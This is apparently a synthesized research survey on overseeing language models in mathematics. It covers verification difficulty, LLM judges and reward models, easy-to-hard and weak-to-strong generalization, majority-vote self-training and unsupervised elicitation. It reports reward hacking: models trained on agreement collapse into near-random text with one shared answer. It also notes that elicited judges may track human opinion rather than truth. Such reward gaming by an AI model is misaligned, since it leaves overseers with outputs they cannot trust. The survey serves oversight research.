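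Sometimes the only obvious way to check an answer is to solve the problem again. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. An answer key spares the experimenter this work, but the judge still has to do it.

How hard an answer is to check can depend on what the checker knows. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices. To test whether AB = C, the checker picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This avoids multiplying the two matrices, and a few repetitions will almost certainly expose a wrong product. A judge that doesn't know the method has to do the whole multiplication. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, incorrectly state that there is no shortcut for this check.

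Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one, especially when many answers are acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of finding two graphs with different structures. Two graphs drawn at random almost always differ, so producing a pair is easy, but confirming that an arbitrary pair differs can take far more work. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. Problem sets with one short answer per question mostly leave out such tasks, so they can make oversight look easier than it would be on open-ended work.

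### How models' errors vary with difficulty

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how checking depends on the problem, the solver and the checker. They used 15 models, none of them close to the best models of 2026, both to solve problems and to check one another's solutions. The mathematics part had 2,347 problems from eight sets, including GSM8K, MATH and AIME. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. The checkers then judged a sample of the solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible.

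On harder problems, the checkers rejected more of the right solutions, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. Their written explanations suggest that they rejected right solutions because they often solved the problem themselves, compared answers, and trusted their own when it was wrong. On hard problems, 39% of false rejections contained a mistake of this kind. This links the difficulty of solving to the difficulty of checking, but only for checkers that work this way.

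The solver's strength mattered more for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Errors in the answer key, which matter more as the solver improves, may explain part of the drop but are unlikely to explain all of it, because obvious errors in the solutions became rarer as solvers improved.

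A better checker helped least on the hardest problems. Zhou and colleagues scored each checker by averaging the share of right solutions it accepted and the share of wrong solutions it rejected, so that guessing would score 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, this score rose steadily with the checker's ability to solve problems. On problems that models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, the score levelled off at around 65%.

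On olympiad proofs, the weaker checkers made the opposite error and accepted almost everything. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers on 1,860 steps from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which experts had spent over 500 hours labelling. The leniency may be partly because these solvers were stronger than those in the study by Zhou and colleagues. But most of the problems also had no short answer to compare, so a checker could not reject a solution merely because its own answer differed. If the lack of a short answer matters, experiments with final-answer problems may show judges becoming too strict as problems get harder, when on proofs they would become too lenient, which is the more dangerous error in training.

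Pandit and colleagues also report that checking is easier than solving. When the three models judged their own solutions, they nearly always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But a checker that accepts every step is correct about exactly the steps the solver got right, so even a little skill at finding errors can put the checker ahead. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that checking is easier.

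A more practical measure is verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues define as the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. In the invented experiment with 200 problems, 84% of the accepted solutions were right, compared with 70% of all solutions, so the gain was 14 percentage points. If the policy solves 95% of the problems and the judge's error rates stay the same, the gain drops to less than 3 points. If the judge also accepts 83% of the wrong solutions, as Qwen2.5-72B did with those from Qwen3-32B, the gain is only 0.4 points. An experiment with a weak policy can therefore make a judge look much more useful than it would be with a strong policy.

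The gain also depends on the subject. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks and found larger gains on GSM8K, AIME and logic puzzles than on questions about science, society and everyday knowledge. On the knowledge questions, a checker needs much the same facts as the solver, and reading the solution supplies few of them. A judge that performs well on mathematics may therefore help much less where the overseer lacks knowledge.

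## Training on easy problems to supervise hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when training a model on easy problems improves its work on harder ones. If this also worked for problems that people cannot judge, developers could train on reliably labelled easy problems and would not have to label the hard ones. A developer can train a model to solve easy problems and hope that it solves harder ones, or train a judge on easy problems and use it to score solutions to hard ones.

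### Weak-to-strong generalization

In a related approach, the overseer labels the hard problems anyway, even though some labels will be wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI, using small models in place of human overseers. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They hoped the large model would infer the intended task and do it as well as it could, rather than copy its supervisor's mistakes. They measured this with the performance gap recovered, using the weak supervisor as the baseline and the large model trained on correct labels as the ceiling.

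On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. The share rose to nearly 80% when the training objective also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On the task closest to oversight, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the large models usually recovered only about 10%.

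In many cases, the large models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It finds that the weak model and the training objective are the main limits on generalization, and that too much training on weak labels does harm.

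Training only on easy problems avoids the wrong labels but leaves the model without labels for hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty by how well people do on them. Models trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300 improved on the test set overall, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

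### Reward models trained on levels 1 to 3

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which started this line of work in mathematics, reported better results. It treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. It used worked solutions and answers for the easy problems but only the questions for the hard ones, and tested on MATH-500. The policies and reward models all started from the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model with extra training on mathematical text.

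They compared two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns from final answers and predicts whether a solution is correct. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, so it needs step labels. These came either from people, in PRM800K, or from Math-Shepherd, a dataset that rates a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the right answer. To get one score for a solution, Sun and colleagues multiplied the step scores or took the lowest. They also trained a combined model on both kinds of data. On test samples with equal numbers of right and wrong cases, the 7B models trained on PRM800K had these accuracies:

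| Reward model | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

A reward model can choose among a policy's attempts in two ways. Best-of-n takes the solution with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and takes the answer with the largest total. In one Level 5 problem, a robot travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours, and the solver has to find the length of a hallway that the robot crosses in 90 seconds. The correct answer, 10 metres, appeared in 99 solutions, but 139 contained a unit error and gave 36. A majority vote would choose 36. The combined model's scores totalled 23.7 for 10 metres and 11.3 for 36, so weighted voting chose the correct answer.

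Weighted voting generally did better than best-of-n, possibly because a single wrong solution with an undeserved high score can decide a best-of-n choice. With 1,024 attempts per problem, this kind of reranking brought the 34B model to 52.5%. Much of that came from the policy and the number of attempts, since 34B policies trained on easy problems already reached 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data, with a simple majority vote over 256 attempts.

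### How much the hard problems improved

Sun and colleagues also used a process reward model to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Their best 7B policy reached 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of earlier work that had used labels from all five levels. The result looks less impressive when the hard problems are counted separately:

| 7B policy | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
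| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

These percentages imply that 238 of the 500 problems were easy and 262 were hard. Reinforcement learning raised the number of easy problems solved from 105 to 128, and the number of hard ones from 39 to 42. The gain of three hard problems could easily be due to chance.

Two training methods reached 34.0%. One used only easy problems during reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on hard test problems fell to 10.7% when Sun and colleagues added hard problems, scored by the reward model, to its training. The other method used hard problems and solved 16.0% of the hard test problems, compared with 15.3% when the policy trained only on easy problems and their answer key.

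The policies trained on PRM800K gained a little more, with accuracy on hard problems rising from 12.2% to 14.9%, but training only on easy problems and their answer key reached 14.1%. The 34.0% figure is therefore weak evidence that a judge trained on easy problems can supervise training on hard ones. The reranking results are stronger evidence, because weighted voting improved on majority voting most clearly on the hard problems.

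The experiment also lacked a usable ceiling, because policies trained on correct answers at all five levels did no better on hard problems than those trained only on easy ones. Sun and colleagues therefore did not report a share of the gap recovered.

### Why judging carried over better than solving

Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do. They start from the idea that checking is easier than solving. An evaluator only has to recognize whether the steps are right, and many of those steps also occur in easier problems. In 132 solutions to a Level 4 problem about a polygon, the generator misused the formula for the sum of the angles and concluded that no such polygon existed. The reward model gave these solutions a combined score of 0.03 and the 94 correct ones a combined score of 17.3.

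Even the outcome reward models seem to have learned something about steps. Although they were trained only on final-answer labels, their outputs agreed more closely with the process reward model's than with the labels. A model that can recognize sound steps can use that ability to evaluate a longer solution, even if it can't write one.

A reranking judge also has an easier task because the policy has already produced the solutions. The judge can succeed only if at least one of them is correct. With many attempts, the policies found a correct answer to nearly every Level 1 problem, but they failed every attempt at many Level 5 problems, so no reward model could have selected a correct answer to those.

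The comparison between judging and solving is uneven, however. Solving also carried over fairly well, since the 34B policy scored 24.8% after training on PRM800K's worked solutions to easy problems only and 25.6% after training on those for all levels. A reward model's choice counted as correct whenever the chosen solution had the right final answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that this can misstate how well a process reward model checks steps, because weak policies often reach right answers through flawed reasoning.

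### What hard examples would have added

Hase and colleagues asked how much better a model would have done if it had trained on hard examples instead of easy ones. Their measure is:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) ÷ (hard − none)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, after training on easy examples, on hard examples and on none. Unlike the performance gap recovered, this formula uses the untrained strong model as its baseline. A strong model may be more accurate than a weak supervisor before it receives any labels, and the supervisor should get no credit for that.

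Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on school and college science, trivia and GSM8K. The main experiment put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. On GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. Easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. When the researchers instead updated the model's parameters on 160 examples, transfer on GSM8K appeared weaker.

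The result held for several measures of difficulty, even though the measures correlated only weakly with one another. But Kordi and colleagues found much less transfer when they used Rasch difficulty as the measure.

Transfer also weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Third-grade examples were still surprisingly useful, but the trend is a problem for extending the method to much harder work.

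Easy examples have a further advantage if people make more mistakes when labelling hard ones. In a test on high-school and college questions, easy training data gave better results than hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, found nearly the opposite. They split hard mathematics problems into easier subproblems and trained Llama-3-8B on either the hard problems or the subproblems, replacing a chosen share of the correct solutions with wrong ones. Accuracy on MATH was about 11 points higher after training on hard problems with 90% wrong final answers than after training on subproblems with 10% wrong answers.

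This is partly because a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many good steps, while a wrong multiple-choice label contains nothing useful. He and colleagues compared two teacher models that both got about 90% of the answers wrong. The teacher with more faulty steps produced a policy that scored 12 points lower on MATH than the other teacher's, and lower than a policy trained on subproblems. The wrong solutions to hard problems in the main experiment also came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one being trained. A human overseer who is weaker than the policy could not be expected to make mistakes as useful for training.

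### From Level 5 to work that nobody can check

Researchers hope that people can one day supervise superhuman systems by labelling only what they understand. Experiments on MATH support this hope only if the step from Level 3 to Level 5 problems resembles the step from human to superhuman work. But people wrote and solved the Level 5 problems, and the experimenters withheld the solutions. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific ones.

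Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They collected 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first error, if any. A model has to find that error or recognize that the solution is sound. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so it cannot score well by accepting everything. Skywork-PRM-7B, for example, scored 70.8 on GSM8K and 53.6 on MATH, but only 22.9 and 21.0 on the two olympiad sets.

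Poor training labels explain some of this. Many of these reward models were trained on step labels that a program inferred from final answers, as in Math-Shepherd. Such labels become less reliable as problems get harder. Among solutions with right answers, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A reward model that they trained on the human labels in PRM800K did better than the others, although its training problems came from MATH. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) also reports some transfer. Its small reward model, trained only on MATH, outperformed another of the same size on both olympiad sets.

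The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still had trouble with the olympiad solutions. They hesitated so much when unsure of the right approach that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even then, the researchers discarded about 30% of all the solutions because too few experts agreed. Testing a judge at the limit of human ability is therefore difficult even in mathematics, and beyond that limit there would be no reference solutions.

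The easy and hard problems in MATH also share subjects, notation and style of solution. A reward model that has learned what correct algebra looks like at Level 2 can use much of that at Level 5. Sun and colleagues found the best transfer in algebra and precalculus and the worst in counting and probability. Counting arguments often fail by leaving out a case, which may be harder to notice when judging one step at a time.

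*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tests the effects of difficulty and form separately. Training on easy instances of a procedure, such as plans with three steps, usually helped with harder instances in the same form, such as plans with five. When the procedure stayed the same but its form changed, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Superhuman work may differ from anything people can label in form as well as in difficulty, and transfer between difficulty levels of MATH is poor evidence about transfer to work that differs in both.

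### Eliciting a skill and teaching it

Ten solved examples are far too few to teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues conclude that their easy examples drew out knowledge the model already had. Such training elicits a skill rather than teaching the model to do something it could not do before. Learning the answer format, a trivial kind of elicitation, does not explain the whole result. The model's performance changed when they used extremely simple questions in the same format, so the difficulty of the examples mattered too.

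One rough test of a problem's difficulty is whether an untrained model ever solves it in many attempts. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines a problem as hard if a model fails all 64 attempts at it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems brought little or no improvement, because the method reinforces the better attempts at each problem, and when every attempt gets zero reward, none is better than the others. The researchers turned the problems into easier formats, and training on these also improved the model's answers to the original versions.

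This may explain why experiments disagree about which problems to train on. With PRM800K, the 7B policy of Sun and colleagues scored 9.2% on hard test problems after reinforcement learning on hard problems alone, compared with 14.1% after training on easy ones. It probably solved too few hard problems during training to earn much reward. By contrast, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on the two hardest of five levels did best across all levels, while those trained on easier problems failed to generalize to harder ones.

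Eliciting a skill the model already has might be enough for oversight. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the overseer only needs to get the model to report what it knows. On this view, an experiment that only elicits a skill is still a fair test of the method, provided that future models have the relevant skill and that it is about as easy to elicit as in the experiment.

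The second condition is doubtful. Models learn from large amounts of human writing, which includes correct solutions to competition problems and discussions of what is wrong with bad ones. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. They expect it to make their results too optimistic, because no such writing exists for superhuman work and a model's knowledge of that work may be harder to elicit. They also tested an image model originally trained without labels. A weaker classifier with 56.6% accuracy supplied the labels, and the stronger model reached 64.2%, which was 41.5% of the way from the weaker classifier's accuracy to its own ceiling. So a skill can be elicited without this kind of leakage, at least in image recognition.

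Easy labels could also elicit the wrong skill. A model trained on problems that people judge reliably could learn to predict human judgments rather than whether a solution is correct, because the labels would be the same either way. The two would differ only on problems that people misjudge. Burns and colleagues think future models may be especially good at predicting what people will say. In mathematics, researchers could find out which skill the model learned by checking its answers to the hard problems against the answer key, but an overseer of superhuman work would have no answer key.

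Contamination could also make transfer look better than it is. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen the hard test questions, with the answers, in training.

### Judging new problems and stronger solvers

A judge trained today will have to assess new problems and the work of better models. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats these as separate challenges, because different models write different steps even when they solve the same problem. Sun and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems, but all their solutions came from Llemma models.

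Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested fine-tuned judges on olympiad-style problems. The judges saw one right and one wrong solution by the same model and had to pick the right one. The weaker models solving the problems got 17% to 26% of them right, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. The researchers trained three judge models in three ways each on solutions by the weaker solvers. All nine resulting judges did worse on solutions by the stronger solvers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

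New problems were often a greater obstacle. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new solutions to problems from the judges' training data and on solutions to unseen problems. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A judge may have learned the answers to the familiar problems, so its results on unseen problems better indicate how it would perform as an overseer.

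Training judges on solutions by the stronger group instead raised their accuracy on such solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. One judge's accuracy had fallen by 4.1 points on the stronger solvers' solutions, and this training raised it by only 0.3. This suggests that the stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect, not just unfamiliar. The training also requires correct labels for the stronger models' solutions. Singh and colleagues took these from an answer key, but an overseer without one would first have to judge the solutions, which is the task the judge was supposed to take over.

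## Agreement among answers as a substitute for labels

An overseer without an answer key can still compare a model's answers with one another. Most mathematics problems have one correct answer with a standard written form, so a program can collect many independent solutions and count how often each answer occurs. If 14 of 20 solutions give 24 as the number of divisors of 360, 24 is probably right. Researchers first used such counts to choose an answer, then to train models, and later looked for labels that agree with one another across different problems.

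### When the most common answer is right

Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and the other attempts are split evenly among fourteen wrong answers, at 5% each. The right answer is then six times as common as any wrong one, so it comes first in a vote among 40 attempts about 98% of the time, even though a single attempt is usually wrong. Researchers call this majority voting even when the winner gets less than half of the votes.

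Now suppose that one wrong answer attracts 35% of the attempts, while the right one still gets 30%. The wrong answer then beats the right one about 73% of the time with 100 samples and over 97% of the time with 1,000, so taking more samples makes the error more likely. An overseer who used the winner's share of the vote as a measure of confidence would trust this wrong answer, at 35%, slightly more than the right answer in the first case, at 30%.

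Voting therefore works best when wrong attempts give different answers, and mathematics problems usually have many possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong attempts give the same answer, so if a model is right 30% of the time, a large vote among its attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer. A judge's verdict on a solution is also a yes-or-no answer, so voting over repeated verdicts helps only on solutions that the judge assesses correctly more than half of the time.

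Errors can also cluster in mathematics. Every solver who counts the divisors of 360 but forgets to add 1 to each exponent in its prime factorization gets 6, and if most attempts contain that mistake, 6 becomes the majority answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such shared errors are a particular problem on complex reasoning tasks.

### Self-consistency

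Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for language models. They showed a model a few worked examples, sampled 40 solutions with some randomness, extracted the final answers and chose the most common one. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even very different ones, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

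On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored zero with or without voting, presumably because it hardly ever produced the right answer.

Self-consistency needs no reward model, unlike the weighted voting that Sun and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model gave it, but this made almost no difference because those probabilities were about equal. Agreement was more informative, since answers with more votes on GSM8K were more often right. An overseer could therefore treat low agreement as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

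### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote as a training reward. Test-time reinforcement learning, as the method is called, trains a model on the test questions without using the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program finds the most common answer. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The model trains on 32 of the solutions, and the process repeats with the updated model, so the most common answer to a question can change during training.

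Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On the mathematics problems, the trained model's single answers were more accurate on average than the original model's majority votes, so it had learned to do more than repeat those votes.

Some of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 (Level 1) and 22.3% of the hardest (Level 5), a surprisingly small difference. Training raised these figures to 71.2% and 39.2%, and the average response to a Level 1 problem fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have reached the limit before giving a usable answer. Some Qwen models improve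 even when trained with random rewards.

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success on hard problems to what they call lucky hits, in which a solution gets the correct reward even though the majority answer is wrong. On the 2024 AIME, the initial majority answers were right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those the answer key would have given. For example, ten solutions to the divisor problem might give the answers 6, 6, 6, 24, 8, 10, 12, 16, 18 and 20. The vote picks 6, so three wrong solutions earn 1 and the only right one earns 0. The other six solutions are also wrong, so their reward of 0 is correct.

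The 92% is less impressive than it looks. If a model solves 12.9% of the problems, giving every solution a reward of 0 would match the key about 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing. In the divisor example, the rewards favour 6 over 24 even though six of the ten are correct.

### How training on agreement collapses

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward on larger training sets and compared it with training on the answer key. On MATH and on past AIME problems, the two methods reached about the same peak accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, training on votes did about as well at first, and its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward suddenly rose. By that point the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly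 every problem. Since all its solutions agreed, they all earned the full reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a model reasoned correctly but gave wrong final answers. After training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. An overseer who read the solutions would have noticed the error immediately, but the reward depended only on whether the final answers matched one another.

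Voting can also entrench an error on a single problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how the majority answer's share of the attempts would grow if each round of training reached its optimum:

new share = (k × old share) ÷ (k × old share + 1 − old share)

Here k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If k is 2, a wrong answer that starts at 35% rises to 52%, 68% and 81% in three rounds, while the right answer falls from 30% to 9%. Actual updates are smaller, but as long as the same answer remains the most common and training keeps raising its share, that share approaches 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had reached a similar result.

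He, Zuo and colleagues compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence. All five improved the model at first and then made it worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong.

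Training on votes remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives the same answer each time it attempts a given problem. All its solutions to that problem then earn the same reward, so the model stops learning from it. On a large set, they think, the model keeps meeting new problems, and giving the same answer to all of them becomes the easier way to earn reward.

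Only some remedies need an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near peak accuracy by monitoring 1% of the problems, but this requires the correct answers to those problems. They also delayed the collapse by training only on the third of the problems with the strongest initial agreement, which does not require a key. Taking all the votes from the original model and keeping them fixed stabilized training, but it also makes any initial wrong majority permanent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check solutions, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

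### Why wrong majorities can still help

He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and its accuracy on other competition problems still improved. This result seems to contradict their analysis.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation of how training with larger batches can succeed despite wrong majority answers. Each update combines the changes computed from many problems and applies them to the same parameters. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct labels tend to push the model in a common direction, while wrong majority answers push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. In the first batch of one training run, the combined update made correct solutions more likely on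 82% of the 76 problems with wrong majority answers.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, and the direction of the update stayed the same. When they instead reversed the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the direction changed badly. So the number of errors mattered less than whether the errors had something in common. The explanation fits the 32 problems less well, because hardly any of them had a correct label to supply the common direction.

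Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, where the errors have something in common. Even on mathematics, the model trained on the answer key ended up ahead of the one trained on majority answers. To rely on voting, an overseer would need to know in advance whether a model's errors are shared, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the field still lacks a formal account of when majority labels are reliable.

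### Labels that predict one another

Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out what a model already knows without giving it any labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this by looking for agreement across problems. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a collection of claims, such as proposed solutions to GSM8K problems, and searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

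score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the method takes one claim, gives the pretrained model all the others with their labels, and records the probability the model assigns to that claim's label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark different answers to the same problem as true. The number α sets the balance between the term for mutual predictability and the term for contradictions.

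The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck early, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters learned to judge GSM8K solutions with 77.0% accuracy from these labels, compared with 78.1% from correct labels. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 90.9% with these labels and 92.0% with correct labels on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that the method does more than reproduce popular opinion, at least on misconceptions that the model has learned to recognize.

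But the method can find only distinctions that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect the sun with quality, and ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes such methods as favouring the set of behaviours that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. On this account, they find the truth only when true labels are the easiest for the model to predict.

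Even then, ICM can end up giving every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. On a set of chatbot replies, it almost always did this unless Wen and colleagues included the penalty for contradictions. For GSM8K, applying the penalty again requires answers that a program can compare, since the program has to detect when two solutions disagree.

Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model trained on ICM labels and one with a reward model trained on human labels. The two did about equally well on average, but the ICM version was worse at mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that the human labels were especially good for those subjects.

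### Three challenges for label-free methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy. Correctness is often the most prominent distinction in the data, the training set contains as many correct examples as incorrect ones, and every question has an answer that the model can give. In February 2026 they published tests without these advantages, and used them to compare the following methods:

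| Method | How it scores a claim | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Does the same after showing the model examples that it labelled itself over several rounds | None |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Finds a direction in the model's internal activations along which a claim and its denial get confident, opposite scores | None |
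| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uses the direction in which the activations for claims and their denials differ most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns a direction from simple "larger than" statements | Easy examples |
| CCS with easy examples | Trains one direction on both objectives | Easy examples |
| Ensembles | Combine many random or PCA directions, weighted by their agreement or by their success on easy statements | None or easy examples |

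They also included random labels and random directions as baselines, and methods trained on correct labels as ceilings. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because earlier work had found that it produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

For the first challenge, each GSM8K prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to identify the correct one. One version of the prompt added that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In other versions, one solution had extra punctuation or was in the past or future tense. Adding the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the changed tense.

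The professor is a good test of what these methods track, because labels that always follow the professor are just as free of contradictions as labels that follow the mathematics, and may be just as easy to predict from one another. The same problem appeared outside mathematics. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

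The second challenge was to learn from unbalanced training sets, which overseers looking for rare failures would usually have. When all the GSM8K solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set. When all were incorrect, they surprised the researchers by doing as well or better. The researchers also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use these examples, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

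The third challenge mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct label. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this as:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores ÷ variance of all scores in an equal mix

Relative confidence is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim the same way, and it approaches 100% if the opinions all get scores near the average for mathematics. Some methods separated correct from incorrect mathematics with an AUROC above 0.8, but all the label-free and easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence below 60%. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal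 answers as correct. Some other methods had mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics.

The researchers had hoped to overcome these problems with ensembles or by combining easy labels with label-free training, but each approach helped only some of the time. The tests did not cover methods that fine-tune the whole model, and their mixture of school mathematics and politics is rather artificial.

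However, the researchers used the answer key to set up some of the label-free methods. They chose the model layer where CCS worked best on GSM8K. CCS and PCA also do not determine which end of their scale means "true", so the researchers chose the end that fitted the correct labels better. An overseer without labels could not make either choice this way, and might never discover that a method had followed the professor.

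### Answers that nobody can match

Proofs, essays and advice have no short final answer to count. All attempts to prove a theorem end with the same statement, so a vote on the last line would be unanimous even if every proof were invalid. Two valid proofs may also have no step in common.

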